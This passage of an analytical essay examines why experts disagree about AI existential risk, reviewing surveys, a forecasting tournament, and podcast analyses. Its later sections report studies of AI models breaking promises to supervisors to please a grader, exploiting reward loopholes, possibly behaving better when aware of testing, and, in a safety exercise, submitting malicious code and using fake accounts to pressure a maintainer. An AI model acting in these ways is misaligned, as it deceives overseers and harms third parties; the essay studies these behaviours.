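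The most serious problem is that mutually supporting beliefs can produce the same pattern as a single factor. Suppose there are no theorists or extrapolators, only people whose answers on five cruxes tend to match. Each pair of matching answers makes a combination of answers 1.5 times as likely as it would be if that pair didn't match. Any two cruxes then have a correlation of 0.36, and 35% of people answer all five alike. Because all the correlations are equal, the three products are equal too, and this network of beliefs passes the test.

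*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which growth in one ability, such as vocabulary, promotes growth in others, such as reasoning. When all the abilities affect one another equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single general intelligence with equal loadings. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that, for yes-or-no answers, a common cause, mutual influence and selective recruitment can be three descriptions of the same probabilities. In that case, no analysis of a single survey, however large, could tell them apart.

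### A study that could decide

The explanations make different predictions about what happens over time, or when someone intervenes. A good study would therefore measure people's trust in multi-step arguments on topics unrelated to AI before mentioning AI.

For example, participants might judge whether an experimental drug passed its final trial. They would first learn that 10% of similar drugs succeeded, then read a five-step argument that this one would work. One person might raise their credence to 50% and another to 15%. Each person's average change across many topics would measure their trust in theoretical argument. Some arguments should have alarming conclusions and others reassuring ones, so that the measure doesn't pick up general pessimism. If researchers chose cases with known outcomes that participants are unlikely to have heard of, they could also learn whether people who trust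 such arguments judge more accurately. Trust in recent trends and in base rates would each need a separate measure.

The questions about AI should come later, ideally in a separate survey some weeks afterwards. The political survey that Joshi describes similarly asked for people's political identity near the end so that it wouldn't influence their other answers. Researchers would also need to ask participants about their profession, their ideas about intelligence and whose opinions on AI they trust. They should recruit people regardless of their views on AI risk, and include students who have not yet thought much about it.

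If trust in theory on other topics didn't predict views on AI, that would be strong evidence against the common-cause hypothesis. If it did, researchers could check whether it still predicted those views within each profession and among people with the same idea of intelligence. They could also check whether the correlations between cruxes shrank when they controlled for trust in theory. A study would need about 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, and nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.1.

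Following the same students for a year or two would help to show whether their trust in theory predicts later changes in their views on AI, or the reverse. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of this kind on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. This would not be expected if both abilities simply reflected a single general intelligence, so the results favoured the explanation that each ability helps the other develop.

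An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would randomly assign some participants to study cases outside AI where long arguments failed, and others to study cases where trends broke. If this changed their answers on several AI cruxes, their trust in theory or extrapolation must have affected their positions. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a short course might not change a lasting temperament.

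In the other experiment, researchers would give participants new evidence about one crux. Participants' views on other cruxes, even those with little logical connection to the first, should also shift if beliefs support one another, but not if temperament is the only link. Researchers would have to choose the evidence carefully, because a theorist who learns that a famous theoretical prediction has failed may start to doubt theory in general, and would then change their mind about several cruxes because of temperament.

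## What studies of the disagreement have found

Researchers have looked for the sources of the disagreement by having concerned and skeptical people argue for eight weeks, surveying AI experts about their beliefs, and comparing the arguments that podcast guests make. None of these three studies measured how far people trust theory on topics other than AI, so they can make the common-cause hypothesis more or less plausible but can't settle it.

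### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in December 2025.

Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were subject experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much in that tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

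Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Participants also debated in an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their credence and none raised it, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared.

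Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side had put them. This also weakens the simple explanation that skeptics haven't heard the case for concern, at least for skeptics who have spent 80 hours on it.

The groups also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being.

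| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement is about pace. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Several skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while organisations adopted the technology. This reasoning fits someone who trusts the base rates of past technologies better than someone who extrapolates from current models and concludes that AI is harmless.

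The two groups disagreed even more sharply about economic growth. The concerned participants gave credences of 15% to 75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 0.1% to 11.2%. But their views on what such growth would mean didn't split along the same lines. Across both groups, ten people said it would raise their credence in catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought AI useful enough to cause such growth would have to be controllable, and others thought it would have to be dangerously capable. A preference for one method may predict whether someone expects explosive growth, but evidently not whether they think it would make catastrophe more likely.

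### What would change each group's mind

Participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened.

An event that would greatly change someone's mind is still a poor crux if it is very unlikely, so Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each change of mind by its probability. This limits how much a skeptic can expect to learn. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%.

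The events that would most change the two groups' credences were quite different. The concerned group's median credence started at 25% and the skeptical group's at 0.10%.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own credence | 6% | 0.10% |
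| Developers build a capable language model that never describes violence, and have strong theoretical reasons to think it never will | 8% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 1.0% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents | 17% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster's credence in extinction from AI reaches 5% | 28% | 1.0% |

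The first row is the clearest sign of a difference in method. The solution would only have to work in principle, and both groups gave it a 5% chance of appearing. It would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk by more than 90% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Several concerned participants also said that the model in the third row reassured them because of the theoretical understanding it would require, not because of the absence of violence.

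But the first row has other possible explanations. If the skeptics had cut their credence in the same proportion, it would have fallen from 0.10% to 0.008%, and some may not have bothered to record such a small change. The concerned side would also choose the experts who decided whether the solution counted, so a skeptic might ignore the announcement because they distrust those experts, whatever they think of theory.

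The skeptics did distrust the five researchers, who include Christiano and Ngo. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about them said that a change of mind among the researchers would make no difference. One explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, there was no obvious reason to follow them later. Among the events that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had come to light. But the result is also what one would expect if people belonged to factions that discount each other's evidence, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulation.

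The best shared crux was the question about evaluators, which used METR's earlier name, ARC Evals. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, while the next best was the most promising for only seven. Learning the answer to the evaluator question would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate, rather than from the two sides compromising. In the more likely case, evaluators find no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the concerned median falls to about 23%. If evaluators did find them, the median skeptic's credence would rise tenfold, but the median skeptic gave this only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it 25%, and some of them would find it partly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators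 could catch such abilities early. So the concerned participants did treat observations, including the absence of the behaviour their theory predicts, as evidence about that theory.

Rosenberg and colleagues saw a pattern in this crux, in which theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the skeptics but real demonstrations of danger would. That fits the common-cause hypothesis. However, the median participant in each group said that four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence would not change their credence. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and the organisers suspected that the question's wording had caused the result.

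The individual estimates are also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median credence in catastrophe, given the two deadly incidents, was 37%. When participants returned to a version of the question for about an hour, the median was 17%, so the incidents had gone from a reason for more worry to a reason for less. People can also predict only roughly what will change their minds. Concerned participants tended to say that particular new policies would hardly affect their credence, but some of them lowered it during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

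### Steps to extinction and steps to survival

One concerned participant offered an explanation of the gap that doesn't mention theory or trends. This person wrote that skeptics tend to list the events that would all have to happen for humanity to go extinct and multiply their probabilities, an approach the participant called "default-success". In the participant's account, concerned people instead list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which the participant called "default-failure".

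The choice of list greatly affects the estimate. Suppose each list has four independent items, and someone gives each item a 50% chance. If extinction requires all four items on its list, its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival requires all four items on its list, the probability of survival is about 6% and that of extinction about 94%. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either list. But the two lists can't both be complete descriptions of the same situation, because if extinction required four separate events, survival would require only that one of them not happen. To choose between the lists, a person has to know which single safeguards would be enough to prevent extinction and which single failures would be enough to cause it.

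The only part of the concerned case that the skeptics missed may be the claim that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned participants put this claim first in their own list of arguments, and that the skeptics left it out when they summarised the concerned side. The skeptics understood the individual arguments, but they may not have seen what the concerned group took as its default.

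In the two framings, both sides multiply the probabilities of several steps, and each doubts the long chain that leads to the outcome it doesn't expect. This makes it harder to say that only one side trusts long arguments. A chain of events also differs from a chain of inferences. "Someone builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, it escapes and it kills everyone" is a chain of events, and a forecaster can reasonably lower the probability with each added event. The argument that a capable agent will maximize expected utility and therefore seek resources is a chain of inferences, and the worry is that one of them is invalid. A skeptic could object to one kind of chain without objecting to the other.

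Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps of logic, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Some skeptics described their doubts as general. One had discussed similar thought experiments at college and concluded that people should treat them with great suspicion. Another said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory has a solid basis in something like mathematics.

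The remark about college is the closest thing the project has to direct evidence for the common-cause hypothesis, because it describes an attitude that predated the person's views on AI risk and wasn't limited to AI. But it is one person's recollection, given during a debate in which that attitude was useful.

Other comments fit the hypothesis less well. Some concerned participants based their worry on trends. One pointed out that extrapolating the growth in computing power leads to dramatic conclusions about what AI will do. Another cited the steady improvement of language models and listed distrust of trend lines as one of the skeptics' main arguments. Both groups also started partly from base rates. The skeptics started from the facts that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants started from the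 extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. So the groups disagreed about which part of the past to use as well as how much to rely on it.

The researchers say they don't know why the two groups prefer different ways of reasoning. They suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. The participants didn't take a personality test, but the researchers noticed that the skeptics were more punctual and answered email more readily, which might mean that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience.

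The study's design makes these explanations especially hard to separate, because nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were. Profession, method and position were therefore correlated from the start. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political questions that resolved within about two years, where base rates are often useful. They may have learned to trust base rates from those questions, or they may have done well on them because they already trusted base rates. The concerned participants might use long arguments only because they are arguing against precedent.

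### Which beliefs go together among AI experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of people who weren't chosen for their views on AI risk, which avoids part of this problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

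The statements formed the two clusters mentioned earlier, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

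The clusters are tendencies, and they overlap. In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements.

The links with knowledge are weak too. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

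Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field takes this to mean that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research rather than disagreement with it. However, temperament may affect what people choose to read.

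People can also accept the theory's conclusion without knowing the theory. In the sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. At least 14% of the sample must therefore have accepted roughly what the theory predicts while knowing at most its name. They may have worked out a similar argument for themselves or got the idea from films.

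Field compares the two clusters with Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy, calling the divide related but distinct. The comparison is reasonable in content, since the "agent" view is about future systems and the "tool" view treats AI like existing software. But Steinhardt was describing ways of reasoning, and the survey asked only for conclusions. Someone could reach the "agent" view by reading Bostrom or by watching models resist shutdown in tests, and would give the same survey answers in both cases.

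One of the answers even counts against the common-cause hypothesis. Safety researchers were the most willing to believe that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, with an average rating of 3.57 out of 5, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. This belief is closer to extrapolation than to theory, because it assumes that present methods will keep working. However, only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven had answered.

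The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, a scenario from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If people differ in method, theorists should respond more to an argument like Russell's and trend-followers to one like Aschenbrenner's. The experiment couldn't show this because Field hadn't measured which method people preferred, and only 87 respondents, about 22 per text, got past this stage. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

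In written comments on what was wrong with the text they had read, one respondent mocked the idea of forecasting AI from orders-of-magnitude improvements over a number of years, and compared it to older predictions of human-level AI based on counting transistors. Another said that trends can't be used to predict the future, or else the respondent would have become rich on the stock market. Neither was defending extrapolation against theory. They may distrust any long-range forecast, which would be a third temperament that the simple division between theory and extrapolation leaves out. Or they may have started from their position on AI risk and attacked whichever method the alarming text happened to use.

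### The arguments people make in public

Podcasts, unlike surveys, record the arguments behind people's beliefs. In *Why They Disagree* (last revised in September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, break the arguments into premises and label each premise by type. Two models did this independently, and a third combined their results.

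The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

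| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and will modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

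Definitions made up the rest. Guests stated a lot of facts but seldom clashed over them.

This is what one would expect if people shared most of the available evidence but projected it forward differently. But Koçak and colleagues also found that, within a given topic, both sides used a similar mix of causal and factual premises. This conflicts with a simple form of the common-cause hypothesis. If concerned people trust theory and skeptical people trust the record, concerned people should use more causal premises and skeptical people more factual ones.

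Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimists made slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises compared with 5.47. The difference remained after controlling for topic, profession, gender and date. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more thoroughly. If one side strongly preferred multi-step arguments, the gap would probably be larger.

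The similar mix counts against the simple form of the hypothesis, but a subtler form could survive, because the labels don't distinguish theory from extrapolation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the risks are exaggerated, says that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, says that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible and that permanent control of a superintelligence would be like building one. The models labelled the claims about countermeasures and perpetual motion as factual, although the first is a base rate and the second comes from the physical theory that Yudkowsky uses as his model of a trustworthy argument.

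However, both men use both theory and extrapolation. LeCun also predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them. That prediction rests on a theory of how AI will spread, since no such assistants existed to observe. Yampolskiy's case depends on the record of complex software, which has always had bugs. Their root disagreements are about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the record of countermeasures still applies. The last is partly a dispute about what the past can be evidence for, so a difference in method should show there.

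The models grouped the causal arguments about existential risk into 70 distinct mechanisms across both sides. The most common pessimistic one, used by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which is close to the theory of idealized agents. The most common optimistic one, used by ten, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. But another optimistic argument, as theoretical as any on the pessimistic side, was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution.

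The division between precedent and theory is easier to see in the same podcast's debate about jobs. 17 optimistic speakers argued that automating routine tasks has moved people into better work, and others said that new jobs have historically made up for those lost. Some pessimists replied that the pattern won't repeat because AI can do cognitive work.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Fridman chose the guests, and people may not argue in an interview the way they reason in private. For 76% of the conclusions in the study, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the models' later comparison of the arguments.

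The study also compares different speakers on a single topic rather than the same speaker across topics. Koçak and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check whether guests who rely on precedent when discussing jobs also do so when discussing extinction. If they don't, it would be hard to argue that a lasting preference for precedent explains their views on either.

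## How well each method has predicted AI so far

Both sides of the dispute say they saw today's AI coming. A fair test of these claims needs advance predictions like those Ngo asked Yudkowsky for. The predictions must be clear enough for opponents to agree on whether they came true, and they must differ between the two methods. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected to predict the next few years by extending straight lines, so smooth progress in those years favours neither of them.

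Judging a track record also requires counting the failures. A person who makes 20 bold claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true, will on average have six successes to quote and 14 failures that a critic could quote.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The skeptics in the eight-week project had all taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The organisers published the scores that September and summarised them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

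Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
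| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. These outcomes are also closer to one surprise than to four, because better language models contributed to all of them. Still, the surprise was bigger for the superforecasters, the group with more practice using base rates.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their predictions more accurate on AI but less accurate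 on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

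That is a good result for trend extrapolation over two or three years, but it may not apply to AI. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, whereas AI benchmark scores changed fast. The institute's summary gives the trend rule's score only for all the questions together, not for the AI questions alone. The trend rule also needs past results to extend, and in 2022 AI had almost none at the olympiad.

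METR's time horizons give some idea of how well extrapolating a trend predicts AI progress. By November 2026, the best models' horizons were about twice as long as the long-run trend had implied in January. The trend was still more accurate than a forecast of no change.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their credences in various long-run catastrophes were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't help the organisers tell whose views on long-run risk to trust, as they had hoped it would.

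This doesn't show that concerned and skeptical people reason equally well about AI catastrophe. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. If the two sides expected much the same by 2025, events up to then couldn't show which side reasons better. A few questions with later deadlines may be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

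### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Nobody has scored theoretical arguments about AI in the same systematic way, so critics and defenders choose their own examples. The best-known list from a critic is in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argues against giving Yudkowsky's credences more weight than those of other people who have thought hard about the subject.

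In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In the same passage, he recalled that a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate would reach the scale of atoms in about 2035. He set that date aside because of recent laboratory advances, but he would have done better to trust the trend.

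In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having deep insights and writing an AI that needed little computing power and could rewrite itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, and Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both. Garfinkel adds that Hanson didn't foresee anything like deep learning either.

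Other items on the list are arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky overrated, including the coherence arguments that Thornley later criticised. These are weaker evidence about forecasting, because they count as mistakes only if Garfinkel is right about the arguments.

Garfinkel calls the examples cherry-picked and says a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. People who seldom make bold claims give critics fewer mistakes to collect. But in the clearest failures, Yudkowsky attached a date or a particular technical route to an abstract argument and was too confident in it. These failures are good evidence against trusting theory to predict dates or technical routes, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a highly capable agent would resist being switched off, since no system before 2020 was capable enough to test that claim.

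The ordinary behaviour of current models is a more direct problem for the theorists. These models mostly help the people who use them every day, and they usually understand what someone meant by a badly worded request, unlike the machine in the old thought experiment. The theorists reply that these models are too weak to gain by defying people, which may be correct. But if the theory predicts that weak systems will behave well whatever their goals, their good behaviour doesn't support it, and nobody can test the theory unless the theorists say roughly when the behaviour should change.

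### Whether models learn to please the grader

Some theorists have made predictions about trained models instead of ideal agents, and researchers can check these predictions sooner. Cotra in 2022 and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2023 described how reinforcement learning might produce reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever brings it reward instead of the task its developers intended.

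A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a helpful one when its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same training run, which included no safety training, then trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

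| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a model that read about the grader in its instructions might not believe the information, or might recognise a test. They saw the same upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about programming style, though its strength varied. The effect of beliefs about two authorities other than the grader changed little during training.

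*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce this result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

Other work supports a broader version of the prediction. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes four games with hidden loopholes. Nobody told the models to exploit the loopholes, but they often learned to when it earned them more reward.

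To people worried about AI risk, these findings look like an early stage of what they feared. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in practice increasingly takes the form of a drive to score well, though it concedes that the drive is still somewhat incoherent. A skeptic can answer that the models learned what their developers rewarded, and that the remedy is to reward better behavior. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had already compared training to a child's upbringing in 2025, so skeptics did not simply make up this reading afterwards.

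The experiments fit both readings, but they support some theories more than others. They most support Cotra and Carlsmith, who had described reward-seeking itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of alien preferences gets less support, because wanting a high score is easy for people to understand and has an obvious source in training. There is little evidence for or against Bostrom's argument that most goals lead to the same means, since the experiment with o3 didn't measure whether models seek resources or try to survive.

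The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens next. If better rewards are enough, reward-seeking should decline as developers improve their graders. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow, because companies are using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising how people train and test them. They also note that a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as an honest model, in which case training could not separate them. This time the forecast was recorded in advance, along with a way to measure the result.

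### The attack during a British safety test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

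Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic normally puts on its public models were off.

A theorist can say that the argument for instrumental convergence predicts this, since a system with a goal found ways to pursue it that nobody had offered and worked around the people in its way. Omohundro and Bostrom had stated the general idea long before, but they did not say how often or when such behavior would appear, and good behavior in all 43 runs would not have refuted their argument. The testers also supplied the goal, so the incident is not evidence that models develop long-term goals of their own.

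A skeptic can point out that the model stayed within the exercise in the other 34 runs and that the testers had removed its normal safeguards. The removal matters when judging how dangerous the public product is, but it doesn't explain why the model deceived a stranger.

A better defence is that the model may have thought nobody real was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The defence therefore covers only some of the behaviour. An extrapolator who expected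 models to do the task and stop should count the rest as a failed prediction, at least for difficult tasks with an obstacle in the way.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The newer models may be better trained, or they may realise more often that someone is testing them.

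Each side had predicted this improvement before it happened. It fits the view of Barnett and his colleagues that developers can repair faults in intermediate systems, since the testers found a fault and later models showed less of it. It also fits Yudkowsky's warning that a clever system may behave well only because it knows what its developers want to see. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. So the improvement alone favours neither prediction. A test that the newer models can't distinguish from ordinary work would help decide between them. Continued good behaviour would favour Barnett and his colleagues' explanation, while a return of the attacks would favour Yudkowsky's.

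### A theory of which traits spread in training

Even a perfect test of today's models can't show what later ones will do. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that built its reputation on testing models for deception, gives this as the reason evaluations are now its second priority. Its first priority is to learn how trends such as longer training tasks shape models' behaviour.

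That requires a theory of training, and part of one already existed in evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection also describes how a trait spreads through a model's answers. A trait here is anything one can score in an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

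ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the two, which is positive when training favours answers that have the trait. The second term covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for a trait like agreement, because whether a given answer to a given question agrees with the user doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 1.1 times as likely and each of the others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%. Rewarding correctness alone is enough to raise this share if agreeing answers happen to be correct more often.

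Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. In runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Estimates from Price's equation closely matched the growth of this tendency.

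That match is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because the equation follows from its definitions and so holds for any training that only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. Calculating ω also requires comparing the model before and after the training step. Soubki and colleagues could therefore measure which traits training had favoured, but forecasting also requires a claim about which traits will correlate with reward.

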